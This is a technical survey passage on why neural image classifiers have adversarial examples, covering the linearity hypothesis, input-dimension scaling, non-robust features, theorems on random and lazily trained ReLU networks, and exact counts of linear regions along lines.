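### When does the score keep up with the attack?

Tanay and Griffin are right that w·x can grow as fast as w·η, but only if w is aligned with the data. The score w·x is a sum of n products wᵢxᵢ. If most of the products have the same sign, the sum grows in proportion to n. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the signs of the pixel values, the sum grows only as √n, like the effect of random noise. In that case, w·η still grows in proportion to n.

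Suppose every weight is +1/√n or −1/√n and every pixel value, after centring, is +0.5 or −0.5. With ε = 8/255, the two cases look like this:

| Image | Attack, ε‖w‖₁ | Score if w and x are aligned | Typical score if they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 1.7 | 28 | 0.5 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 12 | 194 | 0.5 |

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, which equals m·n. In the aligned case, the attack changes the score by about 6% at either size. In the unrelated case, it changes the score by 3.5 times the typical score for the small image and 24 times for the large one. A trained classifier falls in between, since it must be partly aligned with the data to classify anything.

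The overall size of the weights cancels out of this ratio. An experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, is consistent with this. They trained small networks on MNIST with varying amounts of weight decay and attacked them with FGSM. Networks with smaller weights were clearly less confident on the adversarial examples, but no setting was consistently more accurate. Shrinking the weights does not make a network less linear, so the experiment mostly shows the effect of weight size, although Li and colleagues took the confidence result as evidence that linearity matters.

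The enlarged MNIST digits belong to the aligned case. Suppose enlarging an image replaces each pixel with k identical copies. If each copy gets 1/k of the original pixel's weight, a linear classifier's score and ε‖w‖₁ both stay the same. SVM regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the copies share the weight equally. It therefore favours the solution whose vulnerability doesn't grow with image size. This argument doesn't establish whether training a neural network leads to the same solution.

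### Do networks become more vulnerable as images grow?

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, correct the growth rate that Goodfellow and colleagues gave. In practice the mean absolute weight m shrinks as n grows, because people initialise each unit's weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs. This keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the layers. A typical weight is then proportional to 1/√n, and the effect of the attack grows as √n. To stop this growth, weights would have to shrink as fast as 1/n, but in a deep network that would make the signal vanish and training impossible.

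The √n rate does not depend on the choice of norm if the typical change per pixel stays the same. Under an ℓ2 limit, for instance, the gradient's length does not grow with n, but the perturbation's permitted length grows as √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also prove the √n rate for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at initialisation. The proofs no longer apply once training starts, because training makes the weights depend on one another.

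To see what happens after training, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, and trained convolutional networks of similar structure at each size. As the images got larger, the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss grew in proportion to √n and the networks became more vulnerable, while their accuracy on clean images did not change. Tanay and Griffin had used nearly the same manipulation and found the opposite.

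Copying pixels adds no information, so by the argument about dividing weights, some networks for the large images are no more vulnerable than those for the small ones. Ordinary training did not produce such networks, but adversarial training with PGD did. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strengthened the adversarial training, vulnerability depended less on image size and finally not at all, though accuracy began to suffer at about that point. Networks at all four sizes then had the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability.

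During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap widened with √n. This suggests that the growth comes from images outside the training set, where Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest a network tends to return to the gradients it had at initialisation. The weights at initialisation are unaligned, and with unaligned weights the score grows more slowly than the change an attack can make to it.

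The attacks in the size experiment were very weak, changing each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255. A linear approximation to the loss is most accurate for such small steps, so the results don't establish the same growth for larger perturbations. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 at its original size, the limit was 0.5%, and the average size of the gradient almost determined a network's vulnerability, regardless of the training method.

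Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured a 2.4-fold fall in the change per pixel needed to fool their network on photographs of vegetable seeds. Here too the √n rate is much closer than the original formula, predicting a 6.2-fold fall. Adversarial training of that network would have weakened the dependence on n further.

Tanay and Griffin's first objection therefore holds against the claim that dimension alone causes vulnerability. It is wrong if it means that the score always grows as fast as the perturbation's effect, because ordinary networks keep enough unaligned weight for vulnerability to grow with image size. Neither result explains why networks are already easy to fool at 32 × 32 pixels.

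### Fragile features that help accuracy

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks depend on fragile directions because those directions help them classify new images. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each x within the perturbation ball to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

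Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone:

1. Take each training image and choose a target class other than by looking at the image, for example at random.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network assign the image to the target class.
3. Relabel the image as the target class, so that a picture that still looks like a dog may now carry the label "cat".
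4. Train a new network on the relabelled images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

In a harsher version, the true class determines the target, so every dog gets the same wrong label. The features a person can see in the image then lead the new network towards the wrong answer.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
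| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target set by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, whereas guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help classify unaltered photographs. This counts against Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis that adversarial examples in deep networks come from overfitting, since a quirk of the training set would not help on new images.

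A linear classifier's boundary can still tilt because tilting improves accuracy. This happens in the two-dimensional example if x₂ carries a faint signal. Let x₁ have mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and let x₂ have mean ±0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, with the class determining the sign of both means. Either coordinate alone is enough to classify 84% of inputs correctly. The best classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, so it uses x₁ + 100x₂. It classifies 92% of inputs correctly, but its boundary is only 0.02 from each class average, compared with about 1 for the nearest-centroid boundary.

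Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem, with two normally distributed classes and a linear classifier. They show that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance, which treats all directions alike, and the distances that matter for the data. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when variance is equal in every direction. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on low-variance directions, as if they were noisier than they are.

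The linear account explains how thousands of faint changes add up, but it is weakest at explaining why a classifier would learn weights that make them add up to a different class. Non-robust features provide that explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on models being too linear, whereas Ilyas and colleagues blame the data rather than any particular type of model. As evidence, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images then produced a partly robust network.

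The robustness of a network trained on such images depends on the size of the attack. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, its accuracy was 42.2% at ε = 3/255, against 3.7% for a normally trained network. At 8/255 it fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Changing the data alone thus gave far less protection than adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions how useful non-robust features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, which the relabelling experiment doesn't test.

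Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not use such features. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs and identify them by running each example through four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights. If the perturbation barely changes the other networks' output, it probably exploits a quirk of the attacked network. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful adversarial examples at ε = 3/255 changed the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At ε = 8/255, only 0.2% did.

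In a separate test, they made examples designed not to transfer. Random crops, flips and similar changes restored the correct label for 86% of these, compared with 4.5% for ordinary PGD examples. The loss around adversarial bugs also curves sharply. These bugs look more like the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined than the broad regions of the linear account. But they are rare at the perturbation sizes that most robustness research uses.

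### The size of the region a network accepts

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* offers a geometric explanation. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. The researchers sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the samples spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural images of one class spread over only about 10 by the same measure.

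A set with so many dimensions comes close to almost every point. The paper illustrates this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point in the unit cube to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In the paper's simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

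Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds that lay further from random noise. Even the most robust networks had manifolds with about 250 dimensions. The correlation is suggestive, but a manifold's dimension and its distance from noise are not independent. Every sample starts as a different noise image, so if a network becomes confident after a small step, the samples are still mostly noise and spread over nearly every dimension.

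The inputs that a linear classifier accepts with high confidence also fill a region with the full n dimensions, which is everything beyond a flat boundary. The finding is therefore a consequence of the linear explanation, although the paper presents its account as a rival to it.

High dimension isn't enough to cause adversarial examples either, as Tanay and Griffin's half-black, half-white images show. The SVM's region for each class has all 10,000 dimensions, and a random noise image lies almost exactly on the boundary, because the average of its right half is very close to 0.5. But the real images lie far from the boundary, and the classifier has no adversarial examples.

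## What can be proved about near-linearity and adversarial examples in ReLU networks?

A randomly initialised network has weights unrelated to the data, so it classifies no better than guessing. An adversarial example for it is just a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign. Random weights are easy to analyse, and several groups have proved that a small step along the gradient almost always flips the sign. The theorems about trained networks need strong assumptions about either the training or the data.

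### One gradient step on a random two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

f(x) = (1/√k)·(a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x))

with k hidden units and an activation function ψ. Each aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each weight vector wⱼ has d independent normal entries with variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. Here d is the number of input values, written n in the earlier formulas. There are no biases, and x is any fixed input of length √d, so a typical pixel value is about 1.

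If ψ is the ReLU, about half the units are on at x. The output f(x) is a sum of many terms with random signs, so it is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2. The gradient is the sum of aⱼwⱼ/√k over the units that are on, and its squared length is also close to 1/2. If f were exactly linear, the nearest sign change would be at distance |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. This ratio behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so it is below 2 about 95% of the time.

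A step of length 1 or 2 is therefore usually enough, while the input has length √d, or about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image. The perturbation is about 1/√d as long as the input. This is the √n growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived for networks at initialisation.

### Why the gradient barely changes along the step

The calculation works only if the gradient stays nearly constant over the step. Bubeck and colleagues bound the error in the linear prediction. As a fraction of the predicted change, the error is at most the largest relative change in the gradient within one step's length of the starting point. In a two-layer ReLU network, the gradient changes only when a unit switches on or off.

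Few units switch on or off, because a unit's input wⱼ·x is typically about 1 in size and a perturbation of length 1 changes it by only about 1/√d. A unit switches only if its input was already that close to the threshold. For a perturbation of length R, Bubeck and colleagues bound the probability that a unit switches by R√(2 log d/d) + 1/d. When the perturbation is perpendicular to x, the exact probability is the angle between the old and new inputs divided by π. For a 32 × 32 colour image and a perturbation of length 1, that is 0.57%.

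Many units can still switch. In a network with 200,000 hidden units, about 1,150 do, and each adds or removes a vector of length 1/√k. Because the signs aⱼ are random, these vectors mostly cancel, and the gradient changes by only about 11%. If they all pointed the same way, it would change by more than three times its own length. For a 224 × 224 image, the gradient changes by 4%. A network twice as wide has twice as many switching units, but each contributes less, so the percentages stay the same. The network is therefore nearly linear in the tangent sense, even though the step crosses more than a thousand region boundaries.

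However, an attacker chooses the step after seeing the weights and could in principle pick a direction in which the contributions don't cancel. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the gradient change for every perturbation in the ball at once. They check a fine grid of perturbations, then show that at most 4d units can switch between a grid point and the points close to it. Any 4d units together contribute a vector of length about √(d/k), up to logarithmic factors, which is small only if the network is much wider than the input.

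Their theorems hold with probability at least 1 − γ, under these conditions:

| Activation | Minimum width | Condition on the input dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Non-constant, Lipschitz, with a Lipschitz derivative | k ≥ C₁ log³(1/γ) | d ≥ C₂ log(k/γ) log(1/γ) |
| ReLU | k ≥ C₁ d log²d | d/log d ≥ C₂ log⁴(k) log(1/γ) |

A function is Lipschitz if its slope is bounded. C₁ and C₂ are constants that may differ between the rows. In both cases, one gradient step flips the sign of the output, and the step's length is at most another constant times √log(1/γ). The last column gives an upper limit on the width k in terms of d, which is roughly exp(d^0.24) for the ReLU.

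These conditions require very large inputs. With all the constants and log(1/γ) set to 1, the two ReLU conditions cannot both hold until d reaches about 2.4 million, sixteen times the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image. Bubeck and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect begins at much smaller d. In random two-layer networks with d and k both above 50, a gradient step flipped the output's sign for all 10,000 samples. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, though the deeper ones needed larger d and k. The gradient's length and the required step size stayed roughly constant as d and k grew.

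For the ReLU, the proof also works if the attacker replaces the gradient with a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ, which doesn't depend on x. The same direction therefore fools the network at most inputs, provided the attacker chooses its sign to oppose the output. Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity hypothesis. This is fair for random networks, because the single step succeeds there due to near-linearity.

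### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

The first theorem of this kind for Euclidean perturbations did not rely on near-linearity. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) consider random ReLU networks of any constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They prove that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) flips the sign of the network's output within a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

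Their proof shows that the gradient stays long throughout a ball around x. Switching off a unit is equivalent to deleting a column from the next weight matrix. A random matrix with many more columns than rows can lose most of its columns and still map the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of fixed radius. The gradient therefore cannot shrink below a fixed length as long as a constant share of the units in each layer stays on. The output at x is at most about √log d, so following the gradient eventually brings the output to zero. The gradient may turn as it is followed, so the theorem covers gradient flow but not a single step.

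Daniely and Schacham stress that their result depends on the network and not on the data. Earlier theorems showed that for some input distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere, every classifier must have adversarial examples. Their theorem applies to any input distribution, including those for which some other classifier would be robust. They also trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to separate even from odd MNIST digits, scaling each image to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they are trained and their layers don't get narrower with depth.

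Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the need for shrinking layers and returned to near-linearity. Let d_min and d_max be the smallest and largest of the input dimension and the hidden widths. For a fixed number of hidden layers, a single gradient step flips the sign with probability at least 1 − γ if

d_min ≥ c₁(log d_max)^c₂ · log(1/γ)

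The condition holds for large networks if, for example, every width is a polynomial function of every other. The perturbation is at most c₃√(log(1/γ)/d) times the input's length. But c₂ grows linearly with the number of hidden layers and c₃ grows exponentially, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth.

Bartlett and colleagues bound the change in the gradient by splitting it into one term per layer, each caused by the units that switch on or off in that layer. The bound for a layer depends on the narrowest layer before it. Once a ball of inputs has passed through a narrow layer, its image has no more dimensions than that layer has units, so a much smaller grid is enough to check it.

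They also prove that some limit on depth is necessary. If the depth grows as a suitable polynomial in d, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, which has no nearby sign changes. These networks are robust because their output barely depends on the input. How vulnerability declines between constant and polynomial depth is an open question.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, settled another open case, networks whose width grows exponentially with d. Their two-layer theorem requires only that d and k both go to infinity, at any relative rate. The activation must be continuous and non-constant, with a derivative that exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. The probability of success tends to 1, but the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence. They also give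 explicit probabilities for Lipschitz activations and extend the approach to multi-layer networks.

Proving near-linearity only along the gradient, rather than throughout a ball, makes it possible to drop the width limits. The gradient depends on the weights, which complicates the proof, but the activation pattern at x depends on them only through the k numbers wⱼ·x. Once these numbers are fixed, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are still independent normal variables, so the output after a step along the gradient can be analysed directly.

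Montanari and Wu's assumption about the input's length matters for activations with a threshold, such as their example max(0, t − 1). If x is much shorter than √d, every unit receives an input well below 1 and stays off, so a small perturbation doesn't change the output. The two-unit network has the same kind of flat region at (−2, 1).

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the single-step result to random convolutional networks of constant depth whose layers do not widen too quickly. A step of constant length flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. Earlier work by Daniely proved that adversarial examples exist in convolutional networks, but at a larger distance and without a method for finding them. The new proof needs an activation with a continuous second derivative, which excludes the ReLU but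 allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the theorem also holds for the ReLU.

The 1/√d share is also close to the smallest possible. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) determines the steepest slope anywhere in input space for random ReLU networks with L hidden layers and no biases, provided each layer's width is at least of order dL⁶ ln(eL). If the network is scaled so that its output is about as large as the input's length, the steepest slope is √(d·ln(eL)) up to a constant factor. An attacker must therefore move x by at least about 1/√(d·ln(eL)) of its length to flip a typical output. Depth matters little, since √ln(eL) is only 2.4 for 100 hidden layers. If the limit is on the change per pixel, the steepest slope is larger by a factor of √d, but the smallest successful change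 is still about 1/√d of a typical pixel value.

Dirksen and colleagues also find that the slope at any one fixed input is at least of order √d, regardless of depth. If this also holds for Bartlett and colleagues' almost constant networks, their outputs must rise and fall steeply over very short distances without ever changing much. A large gradient at x would then not help an attacker. A steep slope leads to adversarial examples only if it persists along the attacker's step, and most of these proofs use near-linearity to show that it does.

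### Training that barely moves the weights

A very wide network can fit its training data while each weight changes very little, because many tiny changes add up in the output. Theorists call this lazy training. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that two-layer ReLU networks trained this way keep the adversarial examples they had at initialisation.

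They use the same function as Bubeck and colleagues but scale the inputs to length 1 and the initial weight vectors to about √d. A network counts as lazy if no unit's weight vector has moved by more than C₀/√k, for a constant C₀. The output weights stay fixed at ±1. If the width satisfies

max(d^2.4, C₃ log(1/γ)) ≤ k ≤ C₄ exp(d^0.24)

then, for any given input, one gradient step of length of order 1/√d flips the sign with probability at least 1 − γ.

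Adversarial examples arise here because the trained network stays nearly linear in its input, as it was at random initialization. Training changes each of the k units by at most C₀/√k, and each unit enters the output with a factor of 1/√k, so training can change the output by at most C₀ in total. The gradient with respect to the input still has a length of order √d, nearly all of it from the random initial weights. Lazy training therefore can't raise the output far enough above zero, or flatten the slope enough, to prevent the flip. Lazy training is better known for making a network nearly linear in its weights, but that is a separate property and would not by itself produce adversarial examples.

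The theorem holds for all lazy networks around the same starting point at once, so even adversarial training cannot help if it leaves the weights this close to where they began. Wang and colleagues deduce that, for any distribution of inputs of length 1, with high probability every lazy network has a robust error of at least 90%. Gao and colleagues had earlier proved that, in a similar regime, adversarial training comes close to the lowest possible robust error on the training set, but they assumed that the regime contains a robust network. Wang and colleagues see no contradiction between the two results, though their result may mean that this assumption is wrong.

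The relevance of this result to practical networks is doubtful. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d^2.4 is about 230 million hidden units. At that width, with C₀ = 1, each weight vector may move by at most about 1/850,000 of its length. If the other constants are also 1, no width satisfies both the lower and upper limits until d reaches about three million. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from initialisation, so robustness seems to require leaving the lazy regime.

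### Training until the weights settle

Gradient descent can also lead to a fragile network when the weights move far and the starting point no longer matters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained by gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss. Suppose training reaches a point where the network classifies every training example correctly with a total loss below 1. By an earlier theorem, the weights then grow without limit, but their direction converges to a stationary point of a margin problem:

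minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ is the list of all weights and biases. This problem favours networks with small weights among those that fit the data with a margin of 1. For a linear classifier, solving it also maximizes the distance from the training examples to the decision boundary. In a network with a hidden layer, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the examples far from the boundary.

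A small calculation shows the conflict. Take N training inputs of length √d, all perpendicular to one another, with half in each class. Vardi and colleagues construct a robust network with one unit per example. Unit j has the weights 2xⱼ/d, a bias of −1 and an output weight of yⱼ, so only its own example switches it on. Another network fits the same data with two units and no biases. One unit's weights are the sum of all positive examples divided by d, and the other's are the same for the negative examples. The output is the first unit minus the second. With d = 3,072 and N = 1,000, the two compare as follows:

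| Network | ½‖θ‖², after rescaling each unit to minimise it | Perturbation needed to flip a training example |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example | about 1,000 | more than 13.8 |
| Two shared units | 0.8 | 1.75 |

Sharing units makes the weights far smaller, but it also lets an attacker combine small changes in the directions of many examples. Gradient flow need not end at this two-unit network, and a stationary point need not be the best solution. But Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point has the same weakness. The perturbation

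z = η·(y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N)

with a suitable η > 0 and a length of order √(d/N) flips every positive example when subtracted and every negative example when added, provided neither class is a vanishing share of the data.

If the classes are equally large, z points from the average negative example to the average positive one. Tramèr and colleagues fooled MNIST classifiers with this kind of shift, which they computed without a trained model. Because z depends only on the training set, it also transfers to every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach from the same data. A shared linear trend thus appears in the proof, but the theorem relies on the optimiser's bias towards small weights and doesn't require the gradient to stay constant along z.

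The main restriction is on the data. The inputs must have length √d, and the theorem allows at most

N ≤ (d + 1)/(3(max|xᵢ·xⱼ| + 1))

training examples, where the maximum runs over all pairs. For perpendicular inputs this allows about d/3 examples. If two of the inputs have an inner product of just d/10, it allows only three when d = 3,072. For random inputs on the sphere, N can be about √d/log d, and the perturbation then has length d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. That is still much smaller than √d, but larger than the constant length in the random-network theorems.

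Vardi and colleagues also extend the theorem to larger datasets in which only a limited number of examples lie exactly at the margin. In their experiments, the same small perturbation flipped the classification of almost all examples even when the dataset was much larger than d, and the size of the perturbation did not depend on the network's width.

### Directions that training never touches

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi study networks trained on data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Suppose the training inputs have no component in q of the d dimensions. In a two-layer network, each gradient update to a hidden unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no component in those q dimensions either. The weights' components in those dimensions therefore keep their random initial values throughout training.

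In Bubeck and colleagues' scaling, with output weights fixed at ±1 and half the units on after training, the gradient in the unused directions has length about √(q/(2d)). If half the dimensions are unused (q = d/2), this length is 0.5, so under the tangent approximation a perturbation of length 2 reduces an output of 1 to zero. The earlier cancellation argument still applies in these directions, provided training has not left many units close to their thresholds, so the result still depends on near-linearity from initialisation.

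This gives a concrete mechanism for boundary tilting, which Tanay and Griffin attributed to overfitting but which here comes from the initial weights. It also supports Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' suggestion that networks return to their initial gradients away from the training data. Weight decay would shrink the unused parts of the weights at every step, and smaller initial weights would make the network less steep in those directions from the start. Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, so training changes the weights somewhat in these directions too.

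### A bound for random perturbations

The theorems so far concern perturbations that someone chooses to cause an error. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, bounds the effect of random ones, and her result applies to any fully connected ReLU network, trained or not. Let K be the total number of units, and let a be the distance from x to the nearest boundary, counting both the boundaries between linear regions and the decision boundary. A perturbation of length r in a random direction leaves the predicted class unchanged with probability at least

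1 − K·exp(−a²d/(2r²))

The proof extends the argument for why random noise fails to change a linear classifier's prediction. A flat boundary at distance a from x cuts a cap off the sphere of radius r around x, and in high dimensions that cap holds a tiny share of the sphere's surface. Each linear region has at most K flat faces, so the probability that random noise crosses any of them is at most K times the share for one face.

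Kůrková uses this to assess Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of adversarial examples with the rational numbers. She agrees that random testing would rarely find adversarial examples, but rejects the claim that they lie arbitrarily close to nearly every input. Any input not exactly on a boundary has a small ball around it in which the predicted class doesn't change.

The bound is often too loose to be useful because it treats every change of linear region as a possible change of class. With d = 3,072 and K = 10,000, it is informative only if a is at least 7.7% of r. In a random two-layer network of that size, the nearest region boundary is typically about 0.0001 from x, so the bound stops being informative once r exceeds about 0.002. Yet a random perturbation would need a length of about 55, roughly that of the input, to flip a typical output. For a trained network, the bound's usefulness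 depends on how far real inputs are from the nearest region boundary.

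## How large are the linear regions around real data?

Kůrková's bound depends on the distance from an input to the nearest region boundary, and anyone who has the network's weights can compute that distance exactly. Near an input x, the weighted sum that enters hidden unit i, known as its pre-activation, is an affine function vᵢ·x + aᵢ, just as the output is. The unit switches on or off where this sum reaches zero, which is a flat boundary at distance

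|vᵢ·x + aᵢ| / ‖vᵢ‖

from x. The smallest of these distances over all hidden units is the radius of the largest ball around x that fits inside its linear region. For an ℓ2 ball, ‖vᵢ‖ is the Euclidean length of vᵢ, and for an ℓ∞ ball it is the sum of its absolute entries. At (2, 1) in the two-unit network, both pre-activations are 2, so the largest ball has a radius of 1.41 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞.

The distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is tiny if even one unit is near its threshold, and a large network nearly always has such a unit. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick showed that the expected distance in a randomly initialised network is inversely proportional to the number of units. They also showed that the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, although the number of possible activation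 patterns grows exponentially.

The nearest boundary is much closer than the first one crossed by a line in a random direction. In the random network with 10,000 units for which Kůrková's bound was so loose, such a line crosses about 57 boundaries per unit of length. Its first crossing is typically about 0.012 away, over a hundred times the distance to the nearest boundary. The first crossing is so much farther away because the line runs almost parallel to most boundaries, as random noise does to a linear classifier's decision boundary.

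Volume would describe a region's size more completely, but Daroczy (2020) points out in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* that computing it exactly is #P-hard. Daroczy mentions a substitute that is easier to compute, the radius of the largest ball that fits anywhere in the region, which measures how narrow the region is. Most other studies count regions or boundaries along a line, on a two-dimensional slice or in a small ball.

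### Cutting a line into its exact pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine algorithm works through a network one layer at a time to find every point where the network's affine function changes along a line between two inputs. For example, we can add a second layer with a single unit g = ReLU(f) to the two-unit network, then follow the line from (2, 1) to (−4, −1). The position along this line is α, which goes from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

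1. The first layer's weighted sums are affine, so they add no breaks. Along the line, the pre-activation of h₁ falls steadily from 2 to −6, and that of h₂ from 2 to −2.
2. A pre-activation that goes from q to r crosses zero at α = q/(q − r), if that lies between 0 and 1. The ReLU for h₁ therefore adds a break at 2/8 = 0.25 and the ReLU for h₂ adds one at 2/4 = 0.5, which makes three pieces.
3. The next weighted sum, f, is affine on each piece, so its values at the four endpoints (2, −1, 0 and 0) determine it everywhere on the line.
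4. ExactLine now treats each piece as a separate line. On the first piece, f goes from 2 to −1 and crosses zero two-thirds of the way along, so the ReLU for g adds a break at α = 2/3 × 0.25 = 1/6. It adds none on the other pieces.

The line now has four pieces. Since g is zero on the last three, they could be a single piece, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine rarely produces such redundant breaks on real networks. For max pooling, the algorithm follows the line until a different entry becomes the largest in some window.

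In a network with l ReLU layers of d units each, a line through input space is divided into at most on the order of dˡ linear pieces. An analysis of every combination of on and off units may have to cover up to 2^(dl) cases. The actual number of pieces is usually far below either limit because most units never switch along a given line. ExactLine often took seconds on networks with over 60,000 units but over an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of their max-pooling layers.

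An exact method can find behaviour that falls between samples. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along one line of approaching positions, the network advised a strong left turn in the middle of a longer stretch of weak left turns. Evenly spaced test points had missed this. They also found positions behind and to the left of the aircraft where an intruder could cause the network to advise a weak left turn towards the intruder.

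They also counted the pieces along the line from an all-black image to each CIFAR-10 test image to compute integrated gradients, a method that attributes a prediction to individual pixels by averaging the gradient along this line. Since the gradient is constant on each piece, ExactLine gives the average exactly. Researchers had previously approximated it from evenly spaced samples, and on the three networks tested, the usual number of samples gave mean errors of 24% to 45%.

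| Network | Average number of pieces | Samples needed for 5% error, usual method | Samples needed, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium convolutional | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large convolutional | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples. For the large network, 269 samples spaced about 50 pieces apart give the average gradient to within 5%. Many of the gradient changes from one piece to the next must therefore be small or cancel each other out. The gradient could still vary widely around its average, so this result doesn't show that it is nearly constant.

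### Do the region counts refute the linear explanation?

Sotoudeh and Thakur took the linear explanation of adversarial examples to assume that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region. They tested this by following the line from a test image to an FGSM image that the network misclassified. The line crossed many regions, and they concluded that this falsified the explanation's fundamental assumption.

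They then divided the number of pieces by the length of the line and compared the result with that for an equally long line in a random direction. The experiment covered networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On one of the two datasets, the ratios were as follows:

| Training method | Median ratio, FGSM to random | Middle half of the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| PGD | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |
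| DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |

DiffAI trains a network on computed bounds for its output over the whole perturbation ball, instead of on individual attacked images. Sotoudeh and Thakur interpret the ratios as a sign that adversarial directions are unusually non-linear, but the difference is modest. For about a quarter of the lines on the normally trained network, the FGSM direction had slightly fewer linear pieces than the random one. The FGSM line also had to cross the decision boundary, which a random line of that length rarely does. If region boundaries cluster around the decision boundary, FGSM lines would cross more of them even if the attack direction were no less linear.

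Goodfellow and colleagues' argument requires only that a network be linear enough for a step along the gradient to work, so the image and its adversarial counterpart need not share a region. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that if neighbouring regions had nearly the same gradient, the tangent would stay accurate however many boundaries the line crossed. They compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient on each piece of the FGSM line, weighting the pieces by length, and found an average difference of more than 250%.

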